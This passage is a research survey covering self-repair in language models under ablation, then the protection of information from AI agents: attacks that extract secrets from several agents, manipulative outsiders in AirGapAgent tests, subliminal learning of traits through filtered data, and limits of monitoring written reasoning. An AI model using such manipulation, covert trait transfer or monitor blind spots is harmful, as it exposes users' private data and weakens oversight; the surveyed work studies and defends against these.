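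McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They ablated whole layers of attention heads or neurons one at a time, replacing each layer's output with outputs resampled from 15 other prompts. Ablating a layer removes its direct effect and may also disrupt later layers, so the total effect ought to be at least as large as the direct effect, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller.

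When an attention layer was ablated, another attention layer increased its contribution. For example, the heads in layer 20 partly compensated for the loss of those in layer 18. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLP layers also compensated. In the intact model they lower the logit of the leading answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. When middle layers were ablated, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

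It isn't clear why a network should have this ability, since nobody switches off its layers in normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. But DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would favor networks that can compensate.

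McDougall and colleagues explained part of the original case in *Copy Suppression* (2023). One of the negative name movers in GPT-2 small lowers the logit of a word from earlier in the text when the model is already predicting that word. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Clara" less strongly, so this head suppresses it less. The logit for "Clara" therefore falls by less than the name movers had been adding, even if no other head replaces them.

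### Measuring the repair

These studies had looked at a few narrow tasks or at whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads while models read ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

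Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit. Ablating the head by replacing its output with one from an unrelated text normally brings that effect close to zero, a change of about −0.5. If the rest of the network doesn't compensate, the logit should also fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Self-repair can be larger than the head's original direct effect, in which case the model does better without the head. It can also be negative for a head that had been helping. Rushing and Nanda regard this as breakage, because later components do worse without the head's output.

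The experiments covered several model families and included a test of Pythia-1B, an open model, on a million tokens of text. Most heads matter on only a few tokens, so the analysis focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial, and ablating them still reduced the model's performance on average.

Self-repair varies a lot around these averages. For the same head, it might be close to nothing on one token and more than complete on the next. Some heads had direct effects that were often large, yet the size of the effect on a token hardly predicted how much the model would lose there. Rushing and Nanda conclude that no simple rule, such as "later layers restore 70%", would hold for individual tokens. Some kinds of head, including those that just attend to the previous token, also seemed not to be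 repaired at all, though Rushing and Nanda describe this evidence as anecdotal.

### Repair by rescaling

Self-repair appeared even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. In that model, the last layer's heads and neurons run in parallel, so no later head or neuron can compensate for an ablated head. The only remaining step that could compensate is the final LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream vector by a number $S$ proportional to the vector's length.

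A head that helps to predict the correct token usually pushes in much the same direction as other components. Taking its output away therefore tends to shorten the total, and the divisor falls from $S$ to a smaller number $S'$. Every remaining contribution then counts for slightly more. For a head in the last layer, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

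The first term can be large because it scales with the whole logit. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the loss of the head subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. A 2% change in one divisor can therefore produce nearly all the repair in the earlier example without any head or neuron changing its output.

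The effect depends on the type of ablation. For one head in a small Pythia model, the divisor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been contributing to it.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. Elsewhere they write that it explains up to around 30% of the self-repair, which is usually smaller than the direct effect. They had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to get an average, and they advise against treating that average as very precise.

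### Neurons that stop subtracting

The other mechanism, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, resembles copy suppression but occurs in neurons. (Erasure here is done by the network to its own output, unlike concept erasure, which researchers do to a network.) Suppose a head's direct effect adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7, leaving a net increase of 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3, and the formula records a self-repair of 0.7.

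A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. The last MLP layer of Meta's Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head just before it, the single neuron that compensated most offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In a small Pythia model, most of the neurons that compensated had been lowering the correct token's logit before the ablation.

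The neurons that compensate for an ablated head vary with the text, so researchers can't find them once and allow for them. For one head, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed a little, in both directions, and these changes largely cancelled out.

### Finding a backup that looks irrelevant

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give a simple proof that ordinary ablations can miss a backup. Let $q$ be 1 when the name movers are on and 0 when they are off, and let $b$ do the same for a backup. The score for the right name is

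$$\text{score} = q + (1-q)\,b$$

| Name movers | Backup | Score for the right name |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 |
| On | Off | 1 |
| Off | On | 1 |
| Off | Off | 0 |

While the name movers are on, switching the backup head off, or making it slightly stronger or weaker, changes nothing. Gradient-based methods, which estimate the effect of small changes, therefore miss it too. A head unrelated to the task would give the same results. To tell the two apart, researchers have to switch off the name movers and then test each head again.

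Their method does this for GPT-2 small. They ablate each of the 141 other heads in the intact model and record how much the output changes. Then they ablate the three name movers together and repeat the test. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output, the score of head $u$ is

$$\text{growth}(u)=\mathcal{E}(u \text{ with the name movers off})-\mathcal{E}(u \text{ with the name movers on})$$

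In this task, there is a strong case for ablating the backup heads along with the main ones. Gong and colleagues measured how far the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's. Ablating the three name movers lowered this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, which means the right name went from about 13 times as likely as the wrong one to about 10 times. The heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the main ones therefore appeared to matter very little. Ablating the eight known backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of all these heads' individual effects.

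Ranking heads by growth separated the backups from the rest with an AUC of 0.941, though only four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads. The best standard attribution method, which scored heads in the intact model, reached 0.665. The growth ranking's success depends on which heads are ablated. Ablating other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

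They also checked that the backups do some of the repair. With the name movers off, they froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model, and the margin fell by a further 0.57.

The comparison with 0.665 understates how informative intact models are. A much simpler measure, how closely a head's activity rises and falls with that of the name movers, identified the backups with an AUC of 0.93 without any ablation. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only methods that examine one head at a time. Ablating the heads this measure ranked highest matched the effect of ablating the true backups less well, but the AUC suggests that the backups are partly active in the intact model. They directly added 0.57 to the margin while the name movers were on and 1.68 once they were off.

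The evidence from other tasks is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested twelve further cases to see whether growth predicts how much repair a head does. The correlation was positive in eleven, but averaged only 0.12. To use the method, someone must also specify which components to switch off first.

### Ablation as a dose

All these experiments compare a component that is on with one that is off. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that this comparison hides what is going on, and that researchers should vary the signal gradually.

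Four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it gave. In every model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for a little over half of the model's ability to tell true statements from false ones. The dose λ specifies how much of the core's signal is left. At λ = 1 each core neuron has its normal activity, at λ = −1 it has the activity it would have on the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between, so that it doesn't favour either answer.

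If $m$ is that halfway point and $\Delta$ is the neuron's activity on the partner statement minus its normal activity, then setting the neuron to any value $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a core neuron has an activity of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The halfway point is 4 and $\Delta$ is −4. The usual ablations then have very different effects on the true statement:

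| Replacement | New activity | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over both kinds of statement | 4 | 0 |
| Resampled from another true statement | 6 | 1 |
| Resampled from a false statement | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

Only the first of these removes the signal. Resampling from another true statement changes nothing, and zeroing the neuron pushes it further towards "false" than a false statement would. On the false partner, zeroing the neuron gives a dose of 2, which exaggerates the normal signal.

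Mean ablation isn't reliably neutral either, because the halfway point varies from one pair to the next. Ahmad and colleagues also applied their method to GPT-2 small, using pairs of sentences in which the two names trade places. Mean ablation gave a dose outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of the pairs for one name mover and 8% for another. Two studies that both report a "mean ablation" may therefore have done different things.

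### Counterweights

Next they measured how later components respond to the dose. Let $E$ be how much a component supports the right answer, which they find by giving it the activity it would have on the partner statement and seeing how far the margin falls. They propose that within the range from −1 to 1, it follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight because it moves against the core. They call one with a positive γ a relay.

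One neuron in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B has an own contribution of about −1.79 and a γ of −1.16. The line gives a contribution of −1.79 − 1.16 = −2.95 in the intact model and −1.79 when the core is neutral. The neuron therefore works against the right answer in both cases, but less strongly when the core is neutral. An ordinary ablation study would record this difference as a gain of 1.16 and might describe the neuron as a backup.

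Ahmad and colleagues report that 68 of 81 later components, most of them single neurons, follow this law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. But their test for each component showed only that γ isn't zero, not that the relationship is linear. They tested the shape separately by fitting lines to the results at three doses and predicting the results at two doses in between. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the new results about four times as closely, so the relationship is slightly curved. They acknowledge that other smooth shapes would fit as well. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, since they chose components that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake".

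Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether rescaling could explain the response, using the strongest counterweight in each of three models, and found that it accounted for at most 4.5%. This doesn't refute the 30% from Rushing and Nanda. Deletion usually shortens the residual stream, but swapping in the opposite signal also adds something to the stream, so it needn't get shorter. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their figure doesn't apply to deletion. Gong and colleagues provide a better comparison for the backup heads. When they held the divisor fixed during their ablations, the backups kept about 80% of their growth.

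### Recruited or released?

Gong and colleagues write that an ablation can "activate a dormant backup". Ahmad and colleagues disagree. They argue that the later components were already opposing the core before the ablation, and that deleting the core releases them.

The second description is clearly better for neurons that stop subtracting, because they work against the correct answer before the ablation and do so less afterwards. The same is true of the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues swapped the activity of two name movers and looked at ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights, and the copy-suppression head responded about seven times as strongly as the next strongest.

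They also found that the strength of a component's response correlates with how well its incoming weights line up with the core's output (0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model). Anyone can calculate that alignment from the weights without running the model, so the connection must exist before the ablation. But a true backup would also need such a connection to detect that the main component has failed.

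The backup name movers fit the idea of released opposition less well. As a group, they already supported the right name before the ablation, and they supported it about three times as much afterwards. Of the seven backups that Ahmad and colleagues could test, five count as counterweights because their γ is negative, and two showed no measurable response. But a negative γ means only that a head contributes more when the core contributes less, which is also expected of a backup.

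Some of the disagreement between Gong and colleagues and Ahmad and colleagues is only about words. In the simple model that Gong and colleagues use to illustrate dormancy, the backup adds $(1-q)$ to the score when it is on, where $q$ is the name movers' signal. If that signal fades from 1 to 0, the backup's contribution rises linearly from 0 to 1. In the dose account's terms, this is a counterweight with an own contribution of 1 and a γ of −1. The model therefore follows the law that Ahmad and colleagues offer as an alternative to dormancy.

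Rushing and Nanda suggest a mechanism that could be described as either recruiting a backup or releasing it from suppression. Several heads may be able to do the same task, and the first one to do it also adds a signal that the task is done, which suppresses the others. If researchers ablate the first head, the signal disappears and a later head does the task. As evidence, Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers copy names in some ordinary text, and also start copying names when given the input that the name movers normally receive.

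There is still a real question about whether backups respond in proportion to the damage or only once it passes some threshold. To find out, researchers could turn the name movers down in small steps and measure each backup at every step. For a backup whose contribution rises by 1 in total, and a hypothetical threshold at half the signal, the predictions are:

| Name movers' signal left | Rise if proportional | Rise if there is a threshold |
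|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |

The first few reductions in the signal are the most informative, but none of these studies reports measuring them. The smallest change Ahmad and colleagues made removed half of the signal. At that level, most of the heads in GPT-2 small were close to the straight line, which is evidence against a threshold for the stronger ones. For the weakest backups, the difference between the two predictions is probably too small to show in their data. The test should scale the signal down instead of swapping in the opposite name, and hold the divisor fixed, so that neither an added signal nor rescaling can be mistaken for a response.

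It should also allow for heads that influence each other. One of the ten heads in GPT-2 small seemed not to follow the law, because its contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. That head was responding mostly to the copy-suppression head. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled the copy-suppression head along with the name movers, the curve became a straight line. A curve can therefore come from a third component, so a curve alone doesn't show that a backup has switched on.

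Ahmad and colleagues concede that a component would be a genuine case of recruitment if it had almost no link to the core in the intact model and became active only after an ablation. They haven't ruled out that such components exist. Their evidence comes from true-or-false questions and one task in a small, old model, and they measured a single token of the answer in each.

### What ablation studies should report

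Besides how far performance fell, a study should report the type of ablation and the replacement used, including which texts the mean or the samples came from and how many samples there were. When the inputs come in matched pairs, researchers can also calculate the dose for each pair and report how widely it varied.

Researchers who ablate a component should report its direct effect alongside the change in the logit, because a gap between the two is the first sign of self-repair. They should also show how both vary across prompts, since an average can combine prompts where the network doesn't compensate with prompts where it overcompensates. Repeating the ablation with the normalization layer's divisor held fixed shows how much of the gap is due to rescaling. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation, which disturbs the divisor most.

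Researchers who only want to know which components belong to a circuit, the set of parts that carries out a task, can tolerate some repair. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if later layers restore half of what the ablation took away. Repair is more likely to cause mistakes when a component is borderline or when the repair is nearly complete, as it was for the name movers.

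A claim that a component doesn't matter needs the most support. At a minimum, researchers should ablate it together with any likely backups, or hold those backups at their normal output. Ablating the three name movers alone lowers the margin by 0.28, or 11%. When the eight backups are also held at their normal output, the margin falls by about 0.85, or 33%. The 33% figure is the better guide to how much the name movers normally contribute, while the 11% figure is the better guide to how well the model performs without them.

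## Keeping an agent from knowing something

Companies that deploy models as agents, which act on somebody's behalf, often want to keep certain information from them. An agent that books a restaurant table doesn't need its owner's psychiatric history, and many developers would prefer that their public models had little information about making viruses more infectious.

A model can get a fact either from its training data or from what it receives at run time: prompts, files, search results and messages from other agents. An agent that isn't given the fact at run time can still draw on the rest of its prompt and on background knowledge from training. Filtering the fact out of the training data leaves the rest of that data, often hundreds of billions of words, but a model trained from scratch has no earlier knowledge to help it interpret that text.

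### When a refusal is an answer

For the run-time route, computer scientists have had a strict standard since 1982, when Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined non-interference. In their definition, one group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. The same idea works for a secret fact. Let $x$ be everything the restricted party may know, $s$ the secret, and $V(x,s)$ everything this party sees, including refusals, error messages and delays. Non-interference requires

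$$V(x,s)=V(x,s')\quad\text{for every } x \text{ and every pair } s,s'$$

If the system makes random choices, each possible view must have the same probability under $s$ as under $s'$. The clinic that blacked out only positive HIV tests broke this rule.

Database designers met the problem early. A multilevel database holds records at several levels of secrecy and shows each user only those that the user's clearance covers. Users can still sometimes deduce a hidden record from the visible ones, or from the way the database responds, which researchers call the inference problem. Suppose an air force keeps its freight records in such a database. Flight 103 carries either machine parts, which anybody may know about, or missiles, which are secret. A loading clerk without clearance asks what is on board, and the reply depends on the database's policy:

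| Real cargo | Refuse only if secret | Always refuse | Cover story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine parts | "Machine parts" | "Access denied" | "Machine parts" |
| Missiles | "Access denied" | "Access denied" | "Machine parts" |

Under the first policy, "Access denied" means the cargo is missiles. If the two cargoes are equally likely, the refusal gives the clerk one bit of information, as much as an honest answer would. The other two policies satisfy non-interference because the reply is the same whatever the cargo, but a database that always refuses doesn't help someone who has to load the plane.

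Leaving the cargo field blank doesn't solve this. A clerk who takes the blank for an oversight may try to fill it in. The database can reject the entry, which reveals that a hidden one exists, or accept it and overwrite the secret record. SeaView, a multilevel database of the 1980s, could keep both entries, one for each level of clearance, which its designers called polyinstantiation. The entry at the lower level can serve as a cover story.

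A cover story has to fit everything else the clerk can see. If the story is that flight 103 carries machine parts, but the flight has armed guards, which machine parts never do, the clerk won't believe it. The story is also false, like the invented date in the court judgment, and a clerk who does believe it may handle missiles as if they were machine parts.

A chatbot makes the same mistake as the first policy if it denies false rumours of a merger but declines to comment on a true one.

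Non-interference also doesn't limit what the permitted data reveal about the secret. Suppose the secret in the insulin note is the diagnosis field. Changing that field from "diabetes" to "asthma" while leaving the insulin in place doesn't change what the reader sees, so the redacted note passes. In the earlier notation, the rule guarantees $I(S;V\mid X)=0$, but $I(S;X)$ can still be large. To catch the leak, a tester has to vary the patient's actual disease and the prescriptions that follow from it.

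### Harmless answers that add up

Non-interference is hard to check when several agents each hold part of the data. Each answer may be harmless alone, as with the two exclusive-or fields. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) built 119 scenarios of this kind in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*. In one example, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, the second can match them to purchases, and the third has insurance claims. Someone who questions all three learns that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and can infer that he may be worried about his heart.

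Each agent knew what kind of data the others held, but not the contents. The attacker, the open model Qwen3-32B, questioned the agents one at a time, following a correct plan the researchers supplied. The test therefore measures how well agents withhold information, and gives little evidence of how often an attacker would find such a plan unaided. The researchers paired the sensitive questions with harmless ones that also needed answers from several agents.

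The first figure in the table is the share of sensitive cases in which the attacker learned nothing about the secret. The second is the share of harmless questions that succeeded.

| How the agents decided | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned only about their own data | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| Estimated what the asker already knew and wanted | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
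| Pooled their histories, with a veto for each agent | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

The 31% for Qwen3-32B probably reflects no protection, because the harmless questions also failed 31% of the time. These agents weren't distinguishing between the two kinds of question, and the attacker was probably running into ordinary mistakes. The same is true of Gemini in the first row, but GPT-5 did distinguish between the two kinds.

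An agent also needs to know what it has already told the asker. When the researchers gave GPT-5 its history of questions and a list of sensitive combinations, it blocked 92% of the sensitive cases and answered as many harmless questions as before. The same information did not improve Qwen3-32B's results, and it blocked only 30% of the sensitive cases.

Pooling histories gave the best balance for two of the three models, but the pool contains the agents' answers as well as the questions, so every agent can read the pieces that the company had kept apart. Even the best combination, Gemini with pooled histories, blocked the sensitive question and answered the harmless question paired with it in only 62% of pairs. Newer models may well judge better, but they still can't account for information they don't have, such as a name that the asker got from outside the system.

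### Giving an agent only what its task needs

A developer can prevent an agent from leaking a secret by never giving it the secret. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) splits the work between two models. The first, the minimiser, reads the user's task and personal data and selects only the data the task requires. The second receives only that selection and talks to the outside party, such as a restaurant or a recruiter. Messages from outside never reach the minimiser, so an outsider can't manipulate it into releasing more. If the outside party asks for something that isn't in the selection, the user decides whether to share it.

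They tested this on 20 invented people, each with 26 details such as age, medication and favourite food, and eight tasks such as booking a table. Some of the outsiders simply asked for details. Others tried to change the agent's idea of the situation, in one case by announcing an alien invasion. These are the results for Google's Gemini Ultra on the easier questions:

| | Private details protected, plain questions | Private details protected, manipulative questions | Relevant details shared, plain questions |
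|---|---|---|---|
| One model with all the data | 94% | 45% | 99% |
| AirGapAgent | 97% | 97% | 89% |

The separation clearly works against manipulation, but it lowers usefulness by about ten points. The 97% needs careful interpretation because in these multiple-choice tests, a detail counted as protected whenever the minimiser had left it out, even if the second model still picked the right answer. On a harder set of questions with manipulative outsiders, protection was 93% by this measure, but 68% if every correct answer counts as a leak.

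Some of those correct answers were luck, since there were only four options. Others may have come from proxies. Bagdasarian and colleagues point out that an email address made up of a person's first name and surname can reveal their name and hint at their gender and ethnicity. A minimiser that withholds gender but passes on the address can therefore still hint at the person's gender.

Open questions have no answer options to help the second model, and the score on them was 84%. This measure errs in the other direction because it counts anything except a refusal as a failure. The minimiser never passed on whether people had pets when the task didn't call for it, yet the second model declined to answer only 30% of the time, so it must usually have made something up.

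Protection also depended on how precisely the user described the task. When the minimiser was given only the general area, such as health or scheduling, the share of private details it left out fell from 90% to 57%. This fits Ganesh and colleagues' argument that no single privacy tool can suit every use of a general-purpose model. All eleven public tools they examined for protecting prompts were meant for general chatbot use.

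A minimiser should also choose what to remove based on the type of detail, not on what a particular user's entry contains. Otherwise, the removal itself can reveal something about the entry, as with the database.

Testers have a similar difficulty when they try to make a test look like real use, because models can often recognise the test from the cues that remain.

### Clues left in the training data

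A developer who wants a model never to learn a fact could delete every training document that states it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) tested whether a model could work out such a fact from what the remaining documents imply.

The researchers gave five cities, including Paris and Lagos, code names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the distance or direction from the coded city to a known one. In one statement, City 50337 is about 16,900 km from Sydney. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't pick a near neighbour. The researchers also added noise to the distances.

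When asked which city the code stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. A model that had identified the five cities but guessed which code stood for which would be right 20% of the time. The models could also use what they had inferred. They gave a 57% probability to the food common in the coded city when the other options were dishes from neighbouring countries.

Deletion failed here because a few distances are enough to locate a city. One distance places the city on a circle around Sydney. A second narrows it to the two points where the circles cross, and a third usually settles which is right. No statement names the city, but anyone who knows where the other cities are can identify it from a few statements, and GPT-3.5 had already learned those locations. There were thousands of statements, so deleting any one of them would have changed nothing.

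The model made the inference in its weights, during training. It essentially failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 statements in the prompt and didn't let it reason in writing. Someone who monitored only the model's written reasoning would therefore have missed that it inferred Paris from the distances.

The experiment made the inference easy in one respect, because the training set contained only clues, and each clue included its city's code. In real training data, the clues are scattered among billions of irrelevant sentences, and nothing marks them as belonging together. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge this way, because it would take much more complex reasoning. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, so their assessment is probably less reliable for newer models.

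### A preference passed on in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger failure, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter throws out every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
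3. The researchers train another copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats, sometimes with enthusiasm ("Purrfect!"), although nobody could find a cat in its training data.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the explanation that Cloud and colleagues gave, which depends on the two models starting from the same weights. In simplified form, suppose that acquiring the preference moved the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ record how strongly each output on the number lists responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference,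 its weights move by

$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student's step can't point away from the teacher's. As long as the preference for cats affects the numbers at all, copying the numbers moves the student partly towards the weights that also produce that preference. A student that started from different weights has a different $J$, and adding the teacher's $\Delta_T$ to its weights needn't produce the same preference.

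In most later tests, a shared base model mattered a great deal. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tried to pass three animal preferences between the OLMo and Qwen models through numbers, in both directions, and found no transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters passed on some of this skill through its answers to unrelated instructions. But a student built on a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a comparison student whose teacher had no special training. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge can pass a preference to a student through its scores alone, but detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different base model.

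However, a shared base isn't strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small Pythia students on numbers from teachers that shared varying amounts of their history. They counted a run as successful if the student favoured the animal more than every comparison student did.

| What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
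| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The result in the last row occurs far too often to be chance, but the typical gain was under one point even among the successes, so it would rarely matter. The result changes when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities for every next word, a common way to train small models on large ones. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is less mysterious, because much of the information was in the probabilities, which the filter didn't check and which cover words for animals even where the text mentions none. In a version of the test that kept only the teacher's most likely words, leaving animal names out of the calculation sharply reduced the transfer.

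Researchers disagree about what in the numbers carries the preference. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher used each number. The new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier work on larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers mostly destroyed the transfer. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a finding that the transfer depends on a few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Masking those positions mostly removes it. So deletion can work here, but only if the person doing it knows what a teacher with another preference would have written.

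The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for wolves rose from 9% to 50% when the student had the same system prompt in training and testing, but only to 13% when they left that prompt out of the test. They saw the effect when they trained a small add-on to the network, but not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get it by training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. Developers who train one version of a model on another's output have reason to worry about the effect, but it isn't a reliable way to send a message.

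### Text the model never read

Filtering has also had a notable success. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on hazardous biology. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a list of technical terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version sent some of these documents to a small classifier, which could restore them. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

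The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general questions. On hazardous biology, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. From the ordinary multiple-choice questions, the researchers dropped any that three other models could answer from the choices alone, because choosing the longest answer is right 46% of the time on the standard test.

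The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, while methods that suppress knowledge after a model has learned it usually fail within a few hundred.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medicine out of the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They deleted individual medical words and passages and kept the rest of each document. The largest model was then as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they dropped whole documents instead, it was only as bad as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the compute. One reason for the difference is that models learn more from stray sentences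 than one might expect. Rathi and Radford note that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some French from occasional phrases quoted in English documents.

In one version of the method, a marker replaces each medical word, so the model can see where the words were and what surrounds them. But a model that has never been trained on any medical text has little basis for guessing the missing words.

How long the ignorance lasts is less certain. In *DETER* (2026), a filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one at predicting medical articles after training on only 100,000 tokens of them. Additional training to suppress the subject raised this to 2.1 million, still far below the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The two papers' figures measure different things, however, since a model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their vocabulary and style, without learning many facts. Rosati,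 Carbo and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They prove that a model with no information about the deleted material can still learn it quickly, and they dispute that filtering explains the resistance of the *Deep Ignorance* models.

### Why some filters worked

Non-interference suggests telling these cases apart by asking whether the remaining data would change if the secret were different. If City 50337 had been Lagos instead of Paris, nearly every distance would have changed. If the teacher had loved owls, its numbers would have been different, even though no human reader could say how. In both experiments, the filter removed the words but left data that depended on the secret throughout.

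Most of the text left in the biology experiment does not depend on the deleted results. If a virus had mutated differently in a laboratory, the deleted papers would report something else, but a recipe or a football report would read the same. Other papers that build on the result would change too, but a filter that drops every document with two suspicious terms will remove many of them. It will also remove a lot of harmless biology, and a developer who filtered more narrowly to keep that material would probably leave more clues to the deleted results.

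The models also had different starting points. GPT-3.5 had already learned world geography before it was trained on any distances, and the student model that acquired a preference for cats started with the same weights as its teacher. The models with filtered pretraining data started from scratch. This suggests that filtering should work best before a model has learned the surrounding subject, and that the same filter would do less if a developer applied it only to later fine-tuning.

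The biology tests mostly covered particular findings, which a model of that size can hardly know without having read them. A model that reasons much better might derive some other facts from general chemistry and biology, which no developer would filter out. *Deep Ignorance* is therefore good evidence about what small models fail to recall, but much weaker evidence about what a far stronger model could work out.

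Filtering the training data also doesn't stop a model from using the same information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and put the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about a subject they hadn't been trained on. An agent with a search engine can find such passages itself. The researchers suggest that a company could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and let the model consult it only when a trusted user is asking. This works only while the company keeps the model's weights private, since anyone who can download the model can also supply the passages.
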